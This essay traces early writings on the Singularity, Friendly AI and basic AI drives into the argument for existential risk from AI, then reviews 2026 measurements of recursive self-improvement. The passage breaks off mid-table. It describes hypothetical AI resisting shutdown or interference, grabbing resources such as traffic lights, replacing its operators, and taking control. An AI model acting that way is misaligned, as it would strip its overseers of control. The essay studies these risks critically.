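# Early writings on the Singularity, Friendly AI and basic AI drives, and the argument for existential risk from AI that grew out of them

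## The writings, their authors and the argument they led to

The early writings on the technological singularity, Friendly AI and basic AI drives are a loose body of books, essays and technical papers, mostly from 1988 to 2008, about machines that would outgrow, displace or succeed humanity. Their authors included a roboticist, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, a software entrepreneur, a philosopher and a researcher in his early twenties with no formal education beyond high school. Most were outside mainstream AI research, and they disagreed about whether people should fear such machines or welcome them. Between 2008 and 2014, a few authors combined parts of these writings into the argument that a very capable machine whose goals differed from human goals would, by default, end human control of the future, even without malice. According to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic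 sector*, a book chapter on funders of work to reduce such risks, the concern grew from a niche into a mainstream movement only in the 2020s, after generative AI had reached the public.

### The argument in five premises

A convenient name for the finished argument is the divergence argument, since the danger in it comes from a divergence of goals. It has five premises:

1. Machine intelligence can rise quickly, from roughly the human level to far beyond it.
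2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
3. Good goals are hard to specify in a form that a machine could act on.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gain resources and to resist interference.
5. People could not correct the result afterwards.

Each premise rules out one way things might go well. If machine intelligence grew slowly, its faults would show while people could still fix them. If greater intelligence made a machine good, a clever machine with badly chosen goals would recognise the mistake. If good goals were easy to write down, a careful builder would give them to the machine. If a machine needed nothing from its surroundings, it could pursue strange goals harmlessly, as a chess program does. And if people could undo the outcome, the first failure would do harm, but they could recover and learn from it.

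So the argument needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, arrives at about 0.33 for all five. The premises also depend on one another, because speed and resistance to interference are the main reasons for thinking that correction would fail. The words "by default" limit the conclusion to what happens if the builders take no special measures, and leave open whether such measures exist.

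The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, has divided the same case in at least two other ways. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) derives two consequences from five factual theses. *Four Background Claims* (2015) has four premises and starts further back, with the claim that humans have a very general ability to solve problems. In the 2013 text, MIRI was mainly worried that nobody knew how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences, and less worried about "bad" actors.

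### Goals, utility functions and optimizers

The word "goal" means less for a machine than it does for a person. Take the route planner in a car. Its goal is the state of affairs at which its calculations aim, namely the car at the destination, soon. Nobody supposes that the planner longs to arrive. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and it turns a loose goal into something that a program can compute. An optimizer is a system that searches the available actions for the one that scores highest, which for an uncertain world means the highest expected utility:

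EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

For an action *a*, one takes each possible outcome *o*, multiplies its utility by its probability given that action, and adds up the results.

Suppose the motorway always takes 30 minutes, and a short cut takes 20 minutes four times out of five but 60 minutes when the drawbridge is up. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway scores −30 and the short cut −28 (0.8 × −20 plus 0.2 × −60), so the planner chooses the short cut. Now suppose the driver has a train to catch in 40 minutes. A utility function that gives 1 for catching the train and 0 for missing it scores the motorway at 1 and the short cut at 0.8, so the same planner, using the same map and search method, chooses the motorway. The utility function sets the goal, and a programmer can change it separately from the planner's skill at searching.

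The short cut may also run past a school. If the planner's score doesn't account for the children's safety, it will send cars that way at any hour, and a better search will only find more such streets. If the planner could control the traffic lights too, holding every other car at red would raise its score for almost any destination. Preventing a mechanic from disconnecting it halfway would also raise its score. Control of the lights would be a subgoal, pursued only because it is expected to serve another goal, while arrival would be the supergoal, pursued for itself. Real route planners have no such options, and critics and defenders of the argument disagree about, among other things, whether advanced AI systems would resemble a planner that keeps searching for ways to raise a single score.

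### Older roots and the main authors

Parts of the argument are older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and would eventually become the inferior race. Butler wanted every machine destroyed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and eventually take control. His wartime colleague I. J. Good, a statistician, came closest to the later argument. Good wrote in 1959 that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion" (the "intelligence explosion" of his 1965 paper), that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.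 By 1970 he had also seen why being able to switch a machine off might not be enough, because the machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. He therefore wanted people to watch the "motivation" of the machines. Muehlhauser concluded that such ideas developed gradually as they passed from person to person, and the timeline's entries support this. Even a machine's tendency to preserve itself and acquire resources, which later authors derived from theory, already appears in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about an intelligent computer worm.

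Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, opened the later period with his book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but wanted to build them anyway, because he thought only a large, diverse and fast-growing culture could survive the viruses, asteroids and other accidents that would eventually strike it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, gave the best-known account of the technological singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA symposium that March, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

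Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much wider public with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of the magazine *Wired*. He traced his unease to a chance meeting in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. To address the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, he proposed giving up development of the most dangerous technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, treated the danger as a design problem. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the architecture he thought a benevolent machine mind would require, and how such a mind would differ from a human one. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however capable it becomes.

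The remaining two authors supplied much of the argument's later vocabulary. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, named and defined the worst outcomes in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which listed badly programmed machines among disasters such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, asked what self-improving machines would have in common whatever their purpose. He followed a 2007 paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that even systems with harmless goals would need careful design to keep them from behaving harmfully. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

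### Mailing lists and institutes

Most of this discussion took place outside universities, on the internet. The Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, brought together transhumanists, people who hoped that technology would carry them beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky wrote there as a teenager, and Bostrom joined in 1995. Another member was the economist Robin Hanson, who later became a persistent critic of the idea of a sudden leap in machine intelligence. The subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, and Muehlhauser could collect posts only from 1998 onward, so nobody can be very sure who on the list first had which idea.

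In 1998 Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky thought that another contributor, the philosopher Max More, had underestimated how different from humans an AI would be, and he began a long reply. By 2000 it had grown into his first extended treatment of "seed AI", a program built to understand and improve its own design. Around the same time he started his own mailing list, SL4. At a gathering in May 2000, he and two supporters, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, discussed founding an organisation, and in July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, which later became MIRI, set out to create friendly AI. Over the following years, according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission shifted to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. For a long time it did little more than support Yudkowsky's own research. A $100,000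 donation from the investor Peter Thiel in February 2006 was large by its standards.

The subject gained a place at Oxford University in 2005, when the technology writer James Martin, who had heard Bostrom talk about existential risk and transhumanism, gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes the share that went to the new Future of Humanity Institute as a small seed grant, enough for what Bostrom called "a little space" for big questions. As late as 2012, this institute and Yudkowsky's were the only major research institutes largely devoted to existential risk. Formal work began only in the 2000s, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, and the earlier texts had neither a formal framework nor observations to support their large claims. Whether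 these beginnings count against the argument is disputed, but they explain why so many of its early critics and defenders knew one another.

### What counts as an existential risk

The divergence argument concludes with an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defined it. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), with probability as a further dimension. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it came about, it "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

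Bostrom used subjective probability in deciding what counts as an existential risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since shown this to be impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because people could not rule out the disaster at the time. Classing a machine catastrophe as an existential risk therefore does not imply that it is likely. For all existential risks combined, his "subjective opinion" was that it would be misguided to put the probability below 25 per cent. He gave no separate figure for machines.

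He divided existential disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a crunch, human life continues in some form but can never reach "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with far greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but changes gradually and irrevocably until the things that people value have disappeared or nearly so.

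Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence, meaning a faulty machine whose intellect far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, under two of these headings. It is fourth among the bangs, which he ordered roughly by probability, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, and ahead of engineered viruses. In his example, the builders mistakenly raise a subgoal to the rank of a supergoal. They ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Among the shrieks, the machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals its builders gave it. The same kind of mistake can thus end in either class, depending on what survives the machine's pursuit of its goals. Bostrom also listed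 as a shriek a scenario in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on everyone. In that case the machine works as intended and the fault lies with its owners. He thought a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, the usual plot of films, was extremely improbable.

Despite these concerns, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, and before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that superintelligence could help with other dangers.

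Critics have objected that the demand for permanence makes the definition too strict. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom had placed a world war with conventional weapons among the endurable risks, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. The strictness also makes the divergence argument harder to establish. Bostrom observed that trial and error is futile against existential disasters, because a terminal disaster leaves no chance to learn from it. This follows from the definition alone and does not show that a failure of machine goals would be terminal. To show that, the argument has to rely on its premises about speed and resistance to interference.

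The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also causes difficulty because it covers more than humanity. A superintelligent machine built on Earth would originate on Earth and would be intelligent. If it also counts as life, then a machine that killed every human being and carried on would not have annihilated Earth-originating intelligent life, and Bostrom's listing of this case among the bangs fits badly with his own description of a bang. His text supports both the narrower and the wider reading. Directly after the definition, he adds that an existential risk imperils humankind as a whole, and he explains posthumanity as something that "we" might one day become. Yet in a note he considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and classes this as a shriek unless the machine is too limited to count as some form of posthumanity itself, which implies that a machine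 could be posthumanity.

The replacement of humans by machines is therefore an existential catastrophe only under the second half of the definition, and only if the machines' future would be worth much less than the one it displaced. Facts about extinction cannot settle that question of value. Bostrom conceded that nobody can identify shrieks without first knowing what is desirable, and his later paper *Existential Risk* describes what is at stake as the "potential for desirable future development". On almost any view of what is desirable, turning the solar system into a calculator would destroy that potential. A civilization of machines with sciences, arts and attachments of its own might fulfil it, unless machines cannot be conscious, as Good had suggested in 1970. In that case, he wrote, their society might go on in a complex and interesting manner with "no one there to be interested".

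## Why progress was expected to run away once machines did the research

The first premise of the divergence argument, that machine intelligence can rise quickly from the human level to far beyond it, depends on a feedback loop. People do the research that improves machines. Once machines can do that research, each improvement makes them better researchers, so they may make the next improvement sooner. Progress could then run away, climb steadily, or speed up briefly and die away, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next.

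### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The standard form of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which Vinge and many later authors date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

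A machine that surpasses everyone at everything, as Good's definition requires, also surpasses them at designing machines. It is less certain that better machines would lead to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better still, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires improvements that neither shrink too quickly nor take longer and longer to find, and Good's short passage gives no reason to expect them.

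### Vinge's routes and dates

Vinge quoted Good's passage in 1993 and described a wider range of ways the loop might start. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because in humans the hardest development problems already have solutions.

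Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection works, with solutions tested in the world itself. Humans can try out "what ifs" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace people, and could use their advantage to create still more intelligent machines in still less time. Vinge wrote of upheaval within a month or two, or a day or two. The analogy is a reason to expect faster progress, but it gives no way to calculate how much faster, or whether the acceleration would last.

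Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A mind of human quality that ran a million times faster would have "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would require a better kind of thinking. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. The distinction affects the loop because faster chips alone give only the weak kind. Max More, commenting on the essay in 1998, added that a very fast mind of human quality would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

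Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been predicting success within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid the same vagueness, Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Participants at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed widely about how much hardware it would need. Most expected hardware to match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

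Vinge expected that if he was wrong about the Singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably look back on the period as a golden age, but progress would end. Signs that he was right would include machines taking over higher and higher kinds of work, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever sooner. Hardware did level off in one respect, as processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. But the main cause was heat, and manufacturers kept total performance growing by running many processors in parallel.

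### The series that sums to four years

Good and Vinge put no numbers on the loop. Yudkowsky did so in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). Computer speed was doubling about every two years, and he asked what would happen once computers did the research. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening, where the doubling time changes from two calendar years to two "subjective years", meaning years as the machine researchers would experience them. Researchers who think at human speed take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total is

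2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed and computers are 2ⁿ times faster. After ten doublings they are 1,024 times faster, and about 34 hours of the four years remain. Infinitely many doublings fit into those hours, which makes the end of the fourth year a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The series holds the difficulty of research constant, so the hundredth doubling takes as many subjective years as the first. If each doubling required 50% more work than the one before, the intervals would shrink more slowly (2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on) and add up to eight years. If each required twice as much work, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and computers would keep doubling in speed every two years. If each required three times as much, each doubling would take longer than the last.

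The series also requires every part of the research to speed up. Suppose that making and testing each generation of chips takes three months, however fast the researchers think. The intervals between doublings then shrink towards three months. Ten doublings take about six and a half years instead of four, and after that computer speed doubles roughly every three months. This would be extraordinarily fast by any historical standard, but the speed would never become infinite. The series also assumes that the machines replace the human researchers completely and that physics sets no limit to computing speed.

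Yudkowsky's later idea of a seed AI, a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code, is attractive because such a program does not have to wait for a chip factory. The first version need not be brilliant, as long as it can make a better version that can do the same. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from around 2000, Yudkowsky proposed that a private research team develop a seed AI in three stages, and he thought that understanding seed AI better might let a project succeed with fewer resources than he had supposed. A seed AI would still need computing power to test its ideas, and the definition does not rule out improvements becoming harder to find.

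### Three kinds of growth

One equation covers all these cases:

dI/dt = k · Iᵃ

Here *I* is the intelligence of the machines, simplified to a single number, and dI/dt is its growth rate. The constant *k* sets the general pace, and the exponent *a* measures how strongly intelligence contributes to its own growth. Dividing both sides by *I* gives the percentage growth rate, k · Iᵃ⁻¹. How this rate changes as *I* grows depends on whether *a* is below, equal to or above 1.

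If *a* is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as intelligence rises, because the problems become harder faster than the machines become better at solving them. Intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *a* equals 1, the two effects balance and growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time. If *a* is greater than 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. Starting from the level I₀, intelligence becomes infinite at the time

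t = 1 / ((a − 1) · k · I₀ᵃ⁻¹).

With a starting level of 1 and *k* set at one quarter per year, the three kinds of growth compare as follows.

| Exponent | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.9 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 (slowing) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| a = 1 (exponential) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| a = 2 (finite-time) | 2 | 4 | 40 | infinite since year 4 |

The bottom row is Yudkowsky's series, which reaches 2 at the end of the second year and 4 at the end of the third. The rows are hard to tell apart for the first two years, so early measurements would be little help in predicting how such a process ends. An exponent above 1 does not necessarily make the rise sudden. With *a* at 1.1 and the same *k*, the infinite point is forty years away. The divergence argument requires only that progress become too fast for people to correct mistakes, and an ordinary exponential with a large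 *k* could do that. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, and Vinge told his commentators in 1998 that he had never claimed one would. Some limit would make the equation fail first, and people disagree about how far beyond the human level that limit lies.

### Kurzweil's curves and Vinge's wall

Discussions of the singularity often mixed this feedback loop with two other ideas. Yudkowsky separated the three in a 2007 post for MIRI about "three schools" and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

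The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, holds that each advance in technology speeds up later ones, so people who expect the next decades to bring only as much change as the last will underestimate it. In its strong form, the view is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves that can be used to predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is an example. He traced the growth of computing power per dollar through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with each technology taking over as the previous one neared its limits. In 2001 he calculated that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and he later placed the singularity at around 2045. His curve continues without a break when human-level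 machines arrive, whereas Good thought the process would change at that point because the researchers themselves would begin to speed up.

Vinge belongs to the school that Yudkowsky called the event horizon. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody could predict that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do would take equal intelligence, just as predicting each move of the chess computer Deep Blue would take equal skill at chess. The third school is the intelligence explosion of Good and Yudkowsky himself. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has become critical. He observed that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, a chart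 of computing power running smoothly to 2099 contradicts both the claim that the future is unpredictable and the claim that progress accelerates once machines take over the research.

The strong claim of unpredictability would also undermine the divergence argument, whose fourth premise predicts that a superhuman machine will seek resources and resist interference. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians mailing list, gave a good answer to the claim in September 1998, preserved in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). People often compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds with insects trying to understand humans. Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and that this simple rule works well enough for them. People might likewise predict a few important things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. By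 then Vinge himself was defending a milder version of the claim, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past.

### Hanson against the runaway

Robin Hanson objected in the 1998 discussion that the argument lacked numbers. He pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that processors had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. He estimated that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their usual pace, output might double every two years, which would be fast but perhaps slower than what Vinge had in mind.

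Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's series against history. The world's population had tripled since 1930, and the number of people working on computer hardware had grown too, but the doubling time of hardware had not shrunk to match. No one would expect it to halve if the industry doubled its research staff the following year. In his formal comment on Vinge's essay, he explained that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating hardware progress, because the design problems had also become harder.

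Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, better rather than faster thinking, and he expected these to produce several sharp jumps. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, so nobody should judge it by the human curve. He added that with the computing power of a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. But positive feedback alone is compatible with every row of the table above. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and asked why the process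 should become explosive rather than exponential. Yudkowsky gave reasons in his reply to expect sudden gains, but none to expect an exponent above 1.

Vinge joined the discussion too and set out three possibilities: no singularity, a sudden "hard takeoff" or a gradual "soft takeoff". As of mid-September 1998, he thought a very hard takeoff, starting in finely distributed computer systems, was most likely. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage sufficiently complex software. He declined to include the speed of the change in his definition, and Hanson complained that this made Vinge's "dramatic opinions" about timing impossible to discuss.

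Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question at much greater length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. The moves to farming and later to industry had each made the economy double far more quickly than before, and Hanson thought a third such change might come. But he expected the whole economy to share in it, since most gains come from many small innovations that people trade and copy. He doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Groups of tools that improve one another had appeared before, and in his view the bursts of growth they produce usually run out.

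Yudkowsky answered that earlier tools had left the human brain as it was. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving Intel's engineers the computers of 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He thought it a mistake to expect chip progress to drop to the 1998 level in the first case, or to become ten times faster in the second. Computers helped, but the engineers' minds did most of the design work, so the feedback from better computers to further chip progress was weak. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed, the feedback would be far stronger. This is a serious reply to Hanson's historical evidence, because human thought stayed roughly constant throughout the history he cited. For the same reason, history cannot confirm Yudkowsky's own prediction. He seems to have accepted that the debate lacked a common measure. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*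 (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on investment in intelligence and state which historical observations would falsify the alternatives.

### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in 2010. He used "AI" for machine intelligence at the human level, "AI+" for intelligence greater than any human's, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concluded that there will be AI++. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate efforts to prevent them.

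The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent results. Programming or machine learning is probably extendible, but human reproduction is not, although it produces intelligence. The step to AI++ relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor that is another 10 per cent more intelligent, the gains compound instead of shrinking as in the 21 per cent example.

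Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their abilities differed only modestly on the scale of all possible minds, but Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person would have invented nothing important. The example shows that small differences in ability can matter a great deal when two people face the same problems. Self-improving machines, however, would face harder and harder problems, because each generation would solve the easier ones and leave the rest to the next. The thesis was supposed to establish whether each generation's greater ability would outweigh the greater difficulty.

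David Thorstad, another philosopher, argued in 2024 that it probably would not. He thought that such an extraordinary claim needed equally strong evidence, which its defenders had not provided, and that evidence from other fields suggested the opposite. By the late 2010s, the chip industry needed about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of its chips. A process with several necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and energy, materials and physical law also impose limits. Thorstad also argued that performance tends to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

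Chess is a standard example of slow returns. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, published a chart in which the ratings of chess programs rise in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. CITP presented this as a problem for Good's argument, but the rating scale is logarithmic. A player with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so when ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially. The evidence on researchers is stronger because it concerns research itself, though it comes from industries in which a better product did not supply more researchers. Better AI could supply more and better researchers, and only measurements of AI research can settle whether their extra effort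 would keep up with the extra difficulty.

### Measurements in 2026

Such measurements now exist, though most track how much researchers use AI rather than how much faster they progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") reports figures from the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding tool, and code output per person has risen eightfold. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI spending, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. None of these figures measures discoveries, and programmers who can produce code easily will probably write more code of less importance.

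METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a test closer to the loop in which AI improves AI. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder describes the results in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4 per cent a step. Each further 1 per cent had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, though METR called this estimate very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve on the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer a way to interpret such results in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares an AI agent to a robot that picks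 the low-hanging apples. The agent's early gains can look impressive, but they don't imply that it will ever find the harder improvements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to estimate the strength of the loop. Its central quantity, which has the same role as the exponent *a* in the equation above, is the percentage by which the discovery of better algorithms speeds up when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, with human labour and computing power held fixed. The process fizzles out if this quantity is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates without further outside help if it is above 1.

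The total has two parts. Better algorithms can directly make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they also improve AI systems, which then help with the research. The strength of this second effect is the effect of algorithms on AI capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.5, that a 1 per cent gain in algorithms makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent of capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. If each 1 per cent of capability instead speeds up research by 0.7 per cent, the total is 1.06, which is above 1, so growth accelerates. A moderate change in how well AI does research can thus turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

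Cunningham and colleagues measured real-world AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They calculated that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and a 15 per cent gain by about 4. On this estimate, AI does speed up its own development, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, although the gain per point appears to be rising.

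The 9 per cent figure depends on reports from people in the industry, and in a July note two of the researchers behind the paper called the whole calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR 2026). They also said that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues listed many things that could dampen the loop as it strengthens, including shortages of computing power for experiments and of good data, and parts of research that continue to need human judgement. Past progress in algorithms has also depended on ever larger computers, which may be limited by power supplies and capital. And AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else, in which case an acceleration inside the laboratories would have a limited effect outside them.

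A runaway would not necessarily be obvious when it began. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for improvements, much like the one for infections. The idea closely resembles Yudkowsky's chain reaction of 2007. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify one another across generations of AI systems. In this model, a system can cross that threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid below it, for instance because companies spend more on computers. The speed of recent progress is therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold has been crossed.

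Vinge's window runs to 2030, so in October 2026 it has a little over four years left, although the thirty years in his abstract ended in 2023. Of his four routes, AI has advanced furthest, but machines have not yet taken over the direction of progress as he expected, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats systems that can fully build their own successors as a future possibility. An estimate that puts the loop below its threshold does not refute his forecast, because human-led research with larger computers could still produce superhuman intelligence by 2030. Whether upheaval then followed within months or days, as he claimed, would depend on how quickly the remaining research became harder and how much of it had to wait for experiments, chips and electricity.

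## Joy and Moravec on a future that does not need humans

Even without a runaway feedback loop, machines could displace people through ordinary economic competition, as Hans Moravec explained in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998). His account does not assume a machine powerful enough to take over the world or one with a badly chosen goal. Joy quoted the central passage in his *Wired* essay and was alarmed by it.

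### Priced out of existence

Moravec begins with South America ten million years ago, when sea separated it from North America and it had marsupial equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals moved south. Their metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems were only slightly more effective, but he says they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

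He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot firms would compete for matter, energy and space, bidding up prices until people could no longer afford the necessities of life and died out. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the book, describes automated corporations that people own only in name and that compete for customers by inventing products for human enjoyment. Firms could cause this extinction without wanting it, even if each did exactly what its founders built it to do.

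Moravec oversimplified the history of the marsupials. Many of South America's large pouched predators seem to have died out before the northern carnivores arrived, and opossums survived and spread as far north as Canada. A slightly superior competitor does not always eliminate its rivals, so Moravec's claim about people has to depend on his economic argument.

An example with invented numbers shows how the squeeze would work. A household has a fixed income of $30,000 a year and initially spends $12,000 of it on food, housing and heating. The price of these rises by 5 per cent a year because they depend on land, energy and materials, which robot firms also bid for. Everything else gets 10 per cent cheaper each year because robots make it.

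| Year | Cost of necessities | Money left over | What the remainder buys, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
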